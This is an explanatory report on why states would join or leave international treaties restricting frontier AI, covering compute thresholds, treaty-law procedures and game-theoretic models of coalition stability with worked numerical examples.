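# How states join international agreements to restrict frontier AI

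## What it means for a state to join an AI restriction agreement

An AI restriction agreement is an agreement between states to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Most proposals would do this through controls on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Researchers have drafted several such agreements since 2023, but as of October 2026 no treaty of this kind is in force. The evidence about who would join one therefore comes from formal models of how coalitions form and from the record of other treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the climate.

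Whether an AI restriction agreement achieves anything depends largely on which states join. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think a joint US-Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These are rough 2025 figures from advocates of a halt, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If only some states hold back, the delay lasts only until the best-placed outsider catches up.

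### What the agreement would restrict, and why compute

The draft by Scher and colleagues measures a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out. It prohibits new training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. The limit is strict enough to rule out a new training run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025, which the draft estimates took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would also ban any cluster outside monitored sites that has more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems.

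Other drafts would require much less of states, or more, so what a state gives up depends heavily on which agreement it joins. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and finds training thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Some of the proposals would let a single international laboratory train models above the threshold. Under the treaty the paper itself recommends, developers above the threshold face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes can pause a project whose risks it finds unacceptable, but there is no flat ban.

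Nearly all proposed agreements start from compute because governments can find it. Scholefield and colleagues quote an earlier description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that a large data centre is hard to hide, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, and inspectors can count them. The supply chain is also very narrow. Many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). By comparison, each of the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59.

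Agreements usually restrict training, because running a finished model is far harder to police. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running one takes a single cluster of a few chips. Barnett, who also worked on the 2025 draft, adds that no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy.

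Compute is still only a proxy for danger. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, but this is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that now takes ten times the permitted compute would therefore come within the limit in about two years at the slowest rate, or about seven months at the fastest. Techniques for spreading one training run over many small sites would also weaken the limit.

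Some draft agreements restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats research restrictions as a second main part of an agreement, alongside chip controls. They would cover work that advances frontier capabilities or undermines verification, but the paper leaves open exactly which research that includes. Research is harder to inspect than chips, so the 2025 draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers. A state's obligations are unlikely to stay the same after it joins. Members would probably have to lower the compute limit or widen the research ban as algorithms improved.

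### The legal steps of joining

Joining an agreement can involve several legal acts, and a state can complete some of them without becoming a member. The state often signs first. If the treaty makes signature subject to ratification, signing does not establish consent to be bound, according to the United Nations glossary reprinted in *Useful to know in the context of TPP and copyright treaties*, from the Canadian library federation FOPL. The state gives that consent later, by ratifying the treaty, in many countries after a vote in parliament.

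A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties later agree to it. Founders can therefore decide in the text whether latecomers may join. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, notes that accession usually happens after a treaty has entered into force, although the UN Secretary-General has accepted some accessions before that point.

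A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, and only on the states that have consented to it. Treaties often enter into force a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded (Samoa Ombudsman, *Key definitions*, 2022). A state that ratifies early under such a rule risks little, because the treaty's main terms don't bind it until enough other states have joined.

States sometimes leave agreements they have joined. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, give two climate examples, Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol and the US exit from the Paris Agreement. A government therefore has to find membership worthwhile each time it reconsiders, and a reason for joining that disappears after ratification will not keep it in the agreement.

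From here on, "member" means any state that the agreement binds, whatever legal route the state took to join, and "outsider" means any other state.

### The joining condition

Let S be the set of states already inside, and let i be a state outside. Write vᵢ for what state i receives as a member and wᵢ for what it receives as an outsider. State i joins if

vᵢ(S ∪ {i}) ≥ wᵢ(S).

The left side is i's payoff if it joins, including the effect of its own restraint on what the agreement achieves. The right side is i's payoff if it stays out and S remains as it is. The difference, gᵢ(S) = vᵢ(S ∪ {i}) − wᵢ(S), is the gain from joining. *An Almost Ideal Sharing Scheme for Coalition Games with Externalities* (Eyckmans and Finus, 2009) uses the same comparison to test whether members want to leave and outsiders want to enter. The comparison goes back to 1983 work on price cartels. The condition takes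 the other states' choices as given, which is a significant simplification because a government may join in the expectation that others will follow.

The largest benefit of an AI agreement is probably the lower risk of catastrophe, which states receive whether or not they join. If fewer laboratories are racing toward systems that nobody can control, outsiders are safer along with members. Only the extra safety that a state's own restraint produces counts toward its gain from joining. That extra safety is close to zero for a country without a frontier developer, but it could be most of the total safety benefit for the United States or China.

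However, a member loses economic and military advantage. The 2025 draft acknowledges that its terms would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the US lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Barnett argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals militarily. Monitoring could also expose sensitive information, because the draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Some of those chips may be in military data centres that a government does not want foreigners to enter. If states did not trust the monitoring equipment, Barnett expects that as a last resort they might switch chips off and let rivals check that they are off, which would also end the income from running existing models on them.

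The founders control the remaining entries more directly. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He regards access to chips as a key incentive to take part. Scher and colleagues would add security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for members, with economic sanctions if those are not enough. Supplying chips to members raises v, while a chip embargo or sanctions on outsiders lower w, and either change increases the gain from joining. These measures have little influence on a state that can make its own chips and withstand the sanctions, and such a state may well be among those whose restraint matters most.

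### Externalities, and whether membership reinforces itself

Economists classify coalitions by how their growth affects the states left outside. Eyckmans and Finus call this effect a positive externality if a new member makes at least one outsider better off and none worse off, and a negative externality if it makes at least one worse off and none better off. Agreements to supply a public good, such as emission cuts, are the standard example of positive externalities. A customs union that puts a common tariff on everyone else's goods may create negative ones. Eyckmans and Finus report the usual view that positive externalities keep coalitions small by encouraging free-riding (enjoying the benefits of others' restraint while staying outside), whereas negative externalities put pressure on outsiders to join.

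An AI restriction agreement could well have both positive and negative externalities. Countries outside it would gain from the lower risk and lose from a chip embargo, and the balance would differ between a country with large AI ambitions and one with none. Eyckmans and Finus call externalities positive or negative only if the effect on outsiders has the same sign for every possible coalition, so neither label might fit a restriction agreement.

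Even a clear sign would not determine how many states join, because that also depends on how the gain from joining changes as the coalition grows. Membership is reinforcing if each new member raises the others' gain from joining, so that gᵢ(S ∪ {j}) is larger than gᵢ(S), and discouraging if each new member lowers it. Economists call the reinforcing case strategic complementarity, or increasing differences. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) gives the version for choices that vary continuously, in which one player's greater effort never lowers the return on another's. Segal's results in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities* (2003) also depend on whether a party becomes more or less eager to sign as others sign.

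Suppose an agreement has m members, each member receives 2m, and each outsider receives m. Outsiders gain 1 whenever the coalition grows, so the externality is positive. An outsider that joins becomes member number m + 1 and receives 2(m + 1) in place of m. Its gain is 2(m + 1) − m = m + 2, which rises with every new member. Staying out gets better all the time, and joining gets better faster. Other simple payoffs produce the remaining combinations:

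| Each member receives | Each outsider receives | Externality | Gain from joining when m states are in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2m | m | positive | m + 2, rising |
| m + 3 | 2m | positive | 4 − m, falling |
| 0 | −m | negative | m, rising |
| 10 − 2m | −m | negative | 8 − m, falling |

If members receive m + 3 and outsiders receive 2m, a sixth state would lose by joining, although the externality has the same sign as in the first example. The sign shows only whether w rises or falls as states join. Membership is reinforcing when v rises faster than w, or falls more slowly. The last row could describe a club that divides a fixed stock of chips among its members. Each new member reduces everyone's share, so joining becomes less attractive even though outsiders are also doing worse.

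In real settings, too, whether an agreement helps or harms outsiders does not determine whether joining becomes more attractive as membership grows. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Heal and Kunreuther (2012) assume that outsiders benefit from emission cuts exactly as members do, so the gain from joining depends only on costs. The cost of membership falls as more states share the development of new technology and fewer competitors remain unregulated, while the cost of staying out holds steady or rises, for instance through carbon tariffs. The gain from joining therefore grows even though anyone can free-ride on the cuts. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) gives a commercial example in which outsiders are harmed. A monopolist asks buyers to promise not to buy from a rival. Each signature makes the rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts the buyers who have not signed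 but also leaves them less to lose by signing.

The climate argument applies only partly to AI. A state's competitive loss from restraint should shrink as its rivals accept the same limits, and an embargo or sanction does more damage when more suppliers and trading partners apply it. Both effects make joining more attractive as membership grows. But the assumption that members and outsiders get the same benefit fits a small country far better than the United States or China, whose own restraint changes the risk for everyone. Growing membership can also discourage joining. Once the main developers are inside, the remaining states can add little safety by joining, and the last outsider with real AI capacity has no unrestricted competitors. Barnett worries that researchers might move to states that refuse monitoring, which would reward states that stay out. No treaty is in force, so nobody has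 measured which effects are larger.

### The questions put to each case

For each model and treaty in the following sections, we ask why states join or stay out. An answer has to name the entries in v and w that decided the state's choice, and these entries differ considerably between treaties, even those with similar texts.

The order in which states join an agreement can affect which states end up in it only if a state's gain from joining depends on which others are members. In that case, a different set of first members can leave a different set of states outside.

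A new member may raise or lower other states' gain from joining, and the same treaty can have one effect at five members and the opposite effect at fifty.

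## Why large agreements tend to lose members

Economists took the standard model of voluntary treaties from the study of price cartels. The members of a cartel limit their output to raise the price, while firms outside it sell as much as they like at the higher price. A state that restricts its AI development is in a similar position to a cartel member if other states enjoy the added safety without restricting theirs.

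### The two stability tests

The test for whether a cartel holds together comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which proved that in an industry of identical firms, outsiders earn more than members whatever the size of the cartel. The paper also quotes the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1950 that the promoter of a merger gets from other firms "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation". But when a firm leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price falls. A firm gains by leaving only if an outsider earns more at the new price than a member did at the old one.

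Suppose all states are identical. Write v(k) for what each member of an agreement receives when it has k members, and w(k) for what each outsider receives. The agreement is internally stable if no member gains by leaving:

v(k) ≥ w(k − 1).

It is externally stable if no outsider gains by joining:

v(k + 1) ≤ w(k).

An agreement is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. Each state decides by applying the joining condition from the previous section, expecting no other state to join or leave.

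With a finite number of firms, some stable cartel always exists. The proof adds firms to a cartel one at a time until no other firm would gain by joining. The resulting cartel is externally stable because no outsider wants to join, and internally stable because the last firm to join gained by doing so. However, the process may stop after only a few firms have joined. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms.

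Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) applied the tests to environmental treaties. In models of this type, each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the policy that is best for them jointly, while each outsider does what is best for itself. No court or world government can make a state join or stay. Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett concluded that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation.

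### An example with ten states

In an example with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives all ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state that did this alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If all ten did it, each would have a net gain of 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

When k members restrain themselves and the other states do not, each member receives k − 3.5. Members therefore gain from joint restraint only if there are at least four of them. If there are three or fewer, they do not restrain themselves, and every state receives 0.

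| Members | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | A member that leaves receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 |

Suppose all ten states have joined. A member that leaves raises its payoff from 6.5 to 9, because the other nine continue to restrain themselves. Each of those nine now receives 5.5 and could get 8 by leaving. Members continue to gain by leaving until only four remain. Those four receive 0.5 each, while the six outsiders receive 4 each. A member still does better by staying, because if one of the four left, the other three would give up restraint and the leaver would get 0.

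Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give the general rule for this kind of game. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the ratio of the cost of restraint to the benefit it gives each state. Here that ratio is 3.5, so the stable number is four. It doesn't depend on the total number of states, so it would still be four with a hundred states.

The rule also means that, in this model, an agreement has the most members when cooperation is worth the least. If restraint cost each state 9.5, all ten would join, and each would gain only 0.5. If it cost 1.5, only two would join, and the ten states together would get 17 of the 85 that full cooperation offers.

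The example does not determine which four states join, because all the states are identical and each would rather that others joined. If states decide in sequence, their order might determine which ones join, as the next section discusses. New members also do little to attract others. The fourth state gains 0.5 by joining, but every state after it loses 2.5, however many have already joined.

### How far the small number generalises

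In richer models, states choose how much to restrain themselves. Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through a case with ten countries that cut pollution. Each country's benefit is proportional to the total cut, and its cost rises with the square of its own cut. Without an agreement, each country receives 3,800. The stable agreement has three members, which receive 4,600 each, while each outsider receives 6,200. A fourth member would receive 5,600, less than it gets by staying out, so no fourth country joins. The agreement raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, far below the 200,000 that all ten could reach together.

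The three stay together because the other members cut more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Both reactions are credible because the members are doing what is best for them as a group. In a large agreement, though, one departure hardly changes what is best for the rest, so they reduce their cuts only slightly, and the country that left loses little.

The best-known version of this result comes from models in which the damage from pollution and the benefit from emitting are both quadratic. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2006) solves the case in which members set their emissions first and outsiders respond. With more than four countries, there is exactly one stable agreement, and it has two, three or four members. The members' welfare at that size is close to the lowest it could be at any size. If all countries choose their emissions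 at the same time, a stable agreement has at most two members, according to the literature review in *International Environmental Agreements* (Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, 2018).

The limit of four depends on restricting the models' parameters so that emissions always stay above zero. Barrett's 1994 simulations produced stable agreements of any size from two to all countries, depending on the parameters, but he had not ruled out negative emissions. Later authors added the restriction to rule them out, and this gave them the small numbers. Rubio and Ulph (2006), in *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited*, instead let emissions fall to zero but no further, and got Barrett's wide range again. This matters for AI because a ban on large training runs sets an activity to zero, which the parameter restriction excludes. It may be safer to apply Barrett's other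 finding, that when many countries are involved, a large agreement forms only if full cooperation would be little better than no cooperation.

States in these models are usually identical, while the states that matter for frontier AI differ widely. Differences alone do not make large agreements stable. Diamantoudi and colleagues gave two groups of countries different sensitivities to pollution and found no larger stable agreements. If the groups differed strongly, a stable agreement contained countries from only one of them. Other models do produce large agreements among unequal countries, but Grabisch and colleagues point out that the countries that join in one such model contribute little to the common good. The members of an AI restriction agreement would likewise contribute little if none of them developed frontier AI, even if there were a hundred of them.

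The result also depends on what a state expects to happen after it leaves. Under the stability tests, it expects all the others to remain. In a rival tradition that Grabisch and colleagues review, it expects its departure to end the whole agreement, so an agreement of all states is stable. A state might instead work out which others would leave after it. On that assumption, Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis found in *International Environmental Agreements* that stable agreements can be much larger, though not always efficient.

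In the ten-state example, this kind of foresight makes an agreement of eight stable, as well as one of four. With eight members, each receives 4.5. If one left, the remaining seven would receive 3.5 each, less than the 4 they could get as outsiders to an agreement of four. More would therefore leave until four remained. The first state to leave would end up with 4 instead of 4.5, so it stays. An agreement of nine or ten would still shrink to eight, because a state that leaves can foresee that the departures will stop there.

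### Payments, punishments and rewards

Cooperation by all ten states is worth 65 in total, which leaves plenty of money to pay reluctant states to join. Suppose the four members want a fifth. It would lose 2.5 by joining, and its restraint would give the four a combined benefit of 4. They could pay it 2.5 and still have 0.875 each, up from 0.5. But once the fifth joins, any one of the payers can leave. The four remaining members would be enough for restraint to continue, and the leaver would get 4 instead of 0.875.

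Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments among the countries themselves can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. If the first four states in the example could bind themselves to stay, they could pay each of the other six 2.5 to join. The four would end up with 2.75 each and the six with 9 each, so few governments would volunteer to be among the four.

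Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that side payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation an agreement can sustain if the parties have to enforce it themselves. On his account, payments in the ozone treaty mostly shifted the enforcement problem to industrial countries, which had to be held to paying for developing countries' cuts as well as making their own.

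Governments deal with one another year after year, so the threat of future punishment is another possible remedy. If the nine other states threaten to give up restraint for good when one leaves, the leaver would get 9 for one year and 0 from then on. Staying would bring it 6.5 every year, so a patient state would stay. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems, in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome.

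Barrett objects that states can renegotiate. After one leaves, the other nine receive 5.5 each if they continue and nothing if they carry out the threat, so they do better by forgiving it. He reports that once the parties can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible to sustain with even three players. Full cooperation also tends to be hardest to sustain when the gains are largest, because free-riding is then so tempting that only a severe punishment would deter it, and severe punishments hurt those who impose them. An entry-into-force threshold that required all ten states to ratify would face the same difficulty, because once nine had ratified, they would gain by lowering the threshold.

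Governments can keep more members in an agreement by requiring less of them. Barrett describes treaties that every state joins because they demand little, and he thinks a broad, shallow treaty can be the better choice when wider participation lowers the total cost. The AI equivalent would be a compute limit so high that it affected few developers, and such an agreement could include every state without making anyone much safer.

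Rewards reserved for members directly increase a state's incentive to join. In the example, every state after the fourth loses 2.5 by joining, so a fixed benefit of 2.5 for each member would be just enough to bring in all ten. Members must be both able and willing to withhold the benefit from outsiders. States are often unwilling to impose trade penalties because the penalties hurt them too. Barrett thinks the trade penalties in the ozone treaty were credible mainly because members feared that production would otherwise move to non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy.

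Members might be more willing to enforce a chip embargo on outsiders than most other penalties. Exporters would lose sales, but they would also have their own reason not to sell, because an outsider could use the chips to build what the members had agreed not to build.

### Total-effort and weakest-link problems

The models so far fit carbon emissions well, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it. In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) distinguishes global public goods that depend on the combined efforts of all states (total effort) from those that depend on the states that contribute least (weakest link). Cutting emissions is a total-effort problem, while eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem because a single country that fails to eradicate it can reinfect the others. Restricting frontier AI may be closer to eradicating a disease, since one outsider that builds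 a system nobody can control could undo the benefit of every member's restraint.

In this version of the ten-state example, each state still loses 3.5 by restraining itself, but it now gains 10 if all ten do so and nothing if even one does not. A state that expects the other nine to hold back gets a net 6.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. No state can free-ride, because one absence removes the benefit for all. But if a state is sure that another will refuse, it would lose 3.5 by restraining itself and achieve nothing. Full membership and no restraint at all are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what governments expect of each other.

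In theory, identical states need no policy coordination to settle on the better outcome, according to *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020). In laboratory experiments, however, even players in identical positions find coordination difficult, according to *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020).

States that differ also have conflicting interests. Suppose one government takes the danger less seriously and values the benefit at 3 instead of 10. It would lose 0.5 by joining, so it refuses, the agreement fails, and the other nine lose 6.5 each. Side payments work much better here than they do for emissions. The nine can easily cover the 0.5, and none of them can gain by withdrawing its share and leaving, because that would end the agreement. Similarly, Caparrós and Finus find that agreements among unequal players fail without transfers,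 but that inequality may even help when there are transfers. However, the holdout could demand far more than 0.5.

Whether AI is a weakest-link problem depends on how dangerous a single unrestrained developer is. Suppose ten states have frontier developers, and each state that continues development has an independent chance p of causing a global catastrophe. If p is 1%, one state's restraint lowers the total risk by about 0.9 percentage points when the other nine continue, and by 1 point when they have all stopped. Each state's restraint then contributes almost the same amount whatever the others do, as with emission cuts, and the argument for small coalitions applies. If p is 90%, a state that stops while the other nine continue barely changes the total risk, whereas the last state to stop lowers it from 90% to zero. People who disagree about how dangerous a single developer is will therefore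 also disagree about whether a partial agreement is worth having.

The agreement needs only the states that could build such a system. If there are two, then once one has agreed, the other's decision determines whether the agreement works. As better algorithms reduce the compute required, more countries become able to build the system, and the agreement needs them as members too.

Restraint by some states can still gain time. Scher and colleagues, cited in the previous section, guess that China's participation would add about a year and a half if the United States had stopped, and very little if it had not. A developer in third place would add time only once both developers ahead of it had joined. Each of these states' participation therefore makes the others' more worthwhile, which is not the case in the emissions models.

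The costs may be reinforcing as well, because a state probably loses less by holding back when more of its rivals do the same. In the ten-state example, restraint always costs 3.5. If the cost instead falls by 0.5 with each member after the fourth, and the benefits are the original ones, the fifth to eighth states still lose by joining, but the ninth breaks even and the tenth gains. An agreement of all ten would therefore hold together, while one that stalled at seven would shrink back to four.

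## When the order of joining changes who becomes a member

In the previous section's ten-state example, four states restrain themselves and six free-ride. The order in which the states decide can affect which four restrain themselves. Suppose they decide one at a time in an order they all know, each decision is final, and each state looks ahead to what later states will do. We can then find the outcome by starting with the last state and working backwards.

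The tenth state joins if exactly three others have joined, because it then completes the group of four and receives 0.5 instead of nothing. If four or more have already joined, it does better outside. The ninth state anticipates this, so if three states have joined before its turn, it declines, leaves the fourth place to the tenth state and receives 4. If only two have joined, it joins, because the agreement cannot reach four members without it. Every earlier state reasons in the same way and joins only if the agreement needs all the states that have yet to decide. The first six states therefore decline, because at least four states remain after each of them. The last four all join because the agreement needs all of them.

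Any other order also produces four members, so the order determines only which states join and therefore bear the burden. A government that expected this outcome would try to refuse early and make its refusal look final. But treaties usually stay open for accession, so a refusal is seldom final. If the first six states could still join after refusing, the last four might wait for them to do so, and the model would no longer predict which states would join.

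All ten states contribute equally in the example, so the world is equally safe whichever four join. Real states contribute very different amounts. If the states with frontier developers refused first, the late joiners would have little AI development to restrain.

### Reinforcing membership

The order has a different effect if each new member makes the others more willing to join. Suppose that, among four states, A gains by joining even alone, B gains if at least one other state is a member, C if at least two others are, and D if at least four others are. D stays out because there are only three other states.

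If the states can reconsider, every order ends with A, B and C inside. C may refuse at first, but it joins once A and B have. Suppose instead that each state gets only one chance to decide and looks only at who is already in. The result then depends on the order:

| Order of decisions | Members at the end |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| A, C, B, D | A, B |
| C, A, B, D | A, B |
| B, A, C, D | A |
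| B, C, A, D | A |
| C, B, A, D | A |

In the last row, C and then B find no members and decline. A then joins, and D declines because it sees only one member. B and C would both have gained from an agreement of three members.

The order matters in the table only because the states do not look ahead and cannot reconsider later. If C looked ahead, it would know that A will join in any case and that B will therefore join too, so C could safely join first.

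If states that decline can join later, the order of joining does not change who becomes a member, however many states there are. This holds as long as each new member makes joining at least as attractive to the others and no state is exactly indifferent between joining and staying out. If two orders led to different agreements, some state would join in one order but stay out in the other. When the first such state joined, all the existing members would be states that also belong to the other agreement. Since it gained by joining them, it would gain at least as much by joining the other agreement, so it would not stay out. The two agreements must therefore have the same members.

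Even so, states that join one at a time can stop too early. Suppose a fifth state, E, also needs four fellow members, as D does. Once A, B and C are in, neither D nor E gains by joining alone, but if both joined, each would have four fellow members and would want to stay. Agreements of three and of five are therefore both stable. The tipping point between them is four members, because once a fourth state joined, the fifth would gain by joining too. An entry-into-force threshold of five ratifications could get the states past this point, because D could ratify first without being bound until E ratified too.

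If some states do not want to be in the same agreement, the order of joining matters even when states can reconsider. The earlier example of A, B, C and D shows this if we add two rivals, P and Q, each of which joins only if the other is out. Whichever rival decides first joins and has no reason to leave later, so the other stays out. D then has the four fellow members it needs and joins as well, so the agreement has five members either way. But if D would join only alongside P, the agreement would have five members when P decides first and four when Q does.

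Two states competing to host an agreement's only permitted AI laboratory might behave like P and Q. The United States and China probably would not, because each loses less by restricting its AI development if the other does too.

### How a fixed benefit moves the tipping point

Founders can lower a tipping point by offering a fixed benefit, a reward for membership that does not depend on how many others have joined. Let c be the agreement's coverage, the share of the world's frontier AI capacity that belongs to members, counting the state that is deciding. A member receives a fixed benefit V₀ plus an amount that rises in a straight line to ΔV at full coverage, and membership costs it K. If an outsider receives 0, a state joins when

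V₀ + ΔV · c ≥ K,

which means that coverage must be at least (K − V₀)/ΔV. With ΔV = 6 and K = 5, a fixed benefit of 2 makes joining worthwhile once coverage reaches one half. A fixed benefit of 3 lowers the requirement to one third, and at 5 a state would join an agreement with no coverage at all.

A small change in the fixed benefit can have a large effect when states differ in size. Suppose one state has 40% of frontier capacity and six others have 10% each. With a fixed benefit of 2, the large state would receive 2 + 2.4 = 4.4 from joining alone, less than its cost of 5, and a small state would receive only 2.6, so no state joins first. With a fixed benefit of 3, the large state would receive 5.4, so it joins. Each small state that then considers joining would bring coverage to at least 50%, so all six join too.

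The order matters again if the states are short-sighted and each has only one chance to join. With the higher benefit, all seven join if the large state decides first. If it decides last, the small states decline and it joins alone.

The founders may be able to withdraw the extra unit of benefit once all seven states have joined. Each state would still receive 2 + 6 − 5 = 3 at the lower benefit, so none would leave. In the ten-state example, by contrast, a fixed benefit must last as long as the agreement, because every member after the fourth would leave without it.

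The calculation depends on ΔV, which founders could easily overestimate by including safety that outsiders also receive. ΔV should include only the benefits limited to members, such as shared technology, and any penalty on outsiders that grows as more states impose it. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI.

### Bloch's game of proposals

So far in this report, each state has decided only for itself. But governments often negotiate in groups, and one may agree to join only if certain others do too. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models negotiations of this kind.

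The players stand in a fixed order. The first proposes a coalition that includes itself, and the others it names reply in turn. If they all accept, the coalition forms, its members leave the game, and the first of the remaining players makes the next proposal. If a player refuses, that player must make the next proposal. A player can stay out by proposing a coalition of only itself. The game ends when every player belongs to a coalition, even a coalition of one.

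The model's results depend heavily on two assumptions. First, coalitions are irrevocable, so members can neither leave nor admit anyone new. Second, payoffs are fixed. A known rule sets each player's payoff once all the coalitions have formed, and players don't negotiate over shares. The model allows for externalities because each payoff depends on the whole pattern of coalitions. A player deciding whether to accept a proposal therefore has to predict how the remaining players will group themselves.

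If the players are identical, only the sizes of the coalitions matter, and Bloch reduces the game to a choice of sizes. The first player picks a size, the next player not yet in a coalition picks a size from those still possible, and so on until every player is in a coalition. This simpler game gives the same result as the full game if members of earlier coalitions receive higher payoffs than members of later ones. Otherwise a player might turn down an early offer in the hope of joining a better coalition later. If it is also true that no player receives the same payoff under two different patterns of coalitions, only one set of sizes is possible. As in the ten-state game, the order then determines who joins each coalition but not the sizes of the coalitions.

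Bloch applies this to firms that can form cartels. Each firm or cartel chooses how much to sell, and the price falls as total sales rise. In suitable units, if there are s separate sellers, counting each cartel as one, a firm in a cartel of t firms earns

1 / (t(s + 1)²).

If ten firms all compete separately, each earns 1/121. If one stays out and the other nine form a cartel, there are two sellers. The outsider earns 1/9 and each cartel member earns 1/81, which is still more than 1/121. If two stay out, the other eight would earn only 1/128 each in a cartel, so they would not form one. The first firm can therefore stay out safely, but a second firm staying out would prevent the cartel, so the remaining nine form one. For n firms, the cartel's size is the first whole number above (2n + 3 − √(4n + 5))/2, which is about 8.15 for ten firms.

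Such a large cartel depends on members being unable to leave, because a member that left would raise its profit from 1/81 to 1/16. Under the stability tests of the previous section, no cartel of any size would survive in this ten-firm industry. States can usually withdraw from treaties, so the large coalitions in Bloch's game may be a poor guide to how many members a treaty would keep.

Group proposals can also enlarge the agreement in the ten-state example. Under Bloch's rules, the first two states stay out, and the third proposes an agreement among the eight that remain. All eight accept because only four would end up inside if one stayed out, which is also why states with foresight could sustain an agreement of eight in the previous section. When states decided separately, only four joined, because an early joiner could not make its membership depend on whether others joined.

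When players are not identical, the order of proposals does not always affect which coalitions form. In one of Bloch's examples with five players, player a pairs with b, c pairs with d, and e is left alone, whoever makes the first proposal. In another example, with three players, a wants to form a coalition with b, b with c, and c with a. If each player responds only to the current offer and the coalitions already formed, no outcome is an equilibrium under any order, because every possible pair includes a player who would rather be with the third.

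Kóczy (2006), in *Sequential Coalition Formation and the Core in the Presence of Externalities*, examines when the order makes no difference. In a modified version of Bloch's game, he finds that the equilibria that don't depend on the order are the same as the outcomes in the pessimistic recursive core. Roughly, these are the outcomes that no group would abandon if it worked out how everyone else would regroup and assumed the worst where several regroupings were possible. The membership of an agreement in this set doesn't depend on who proposes first.

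### When states bargain over payoffs

Fixed payoffs are a strong assumption for a treaty, because the parties can negotiate over who receives chips, money or exemptions. In *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, Ray and Vohra (1999) keep most of Bloch's procedure but let each proposal name a coalition and how its members would divide its earnings. Those earnings depend on which other coalitions form later, so the proposal has to specify a division for every possibility. A refusal also causes delay, and players value later payoffs less.

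The change makes little difference for identical players, and Ray and Vohra call their results "a vindication of Bloch's assumptions". It can matter more when players differ. Bloch notes that his example with a, b and c would have an equilibrium if the three could divide their earnings freely, because a player could then offer a better share to a partner that would otherwise prefer someone else.

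However, bargaining does not ensure that everyone joins. Ray and Vohra compare two cases with three players each. In the first, three firms are considering a cartel that would earn 36 in total, or 12 per firm (profits are scaled to give whole numbers). If one firm left and the other two stayed together, the firm that left would earn 16 and the other two would earn 8 each. But those two would then split up as well, because each firm earns 9 when all three are separate. A firm that foresees this stays in the cartel, because leaving would reduce its profit from 12 to 9.

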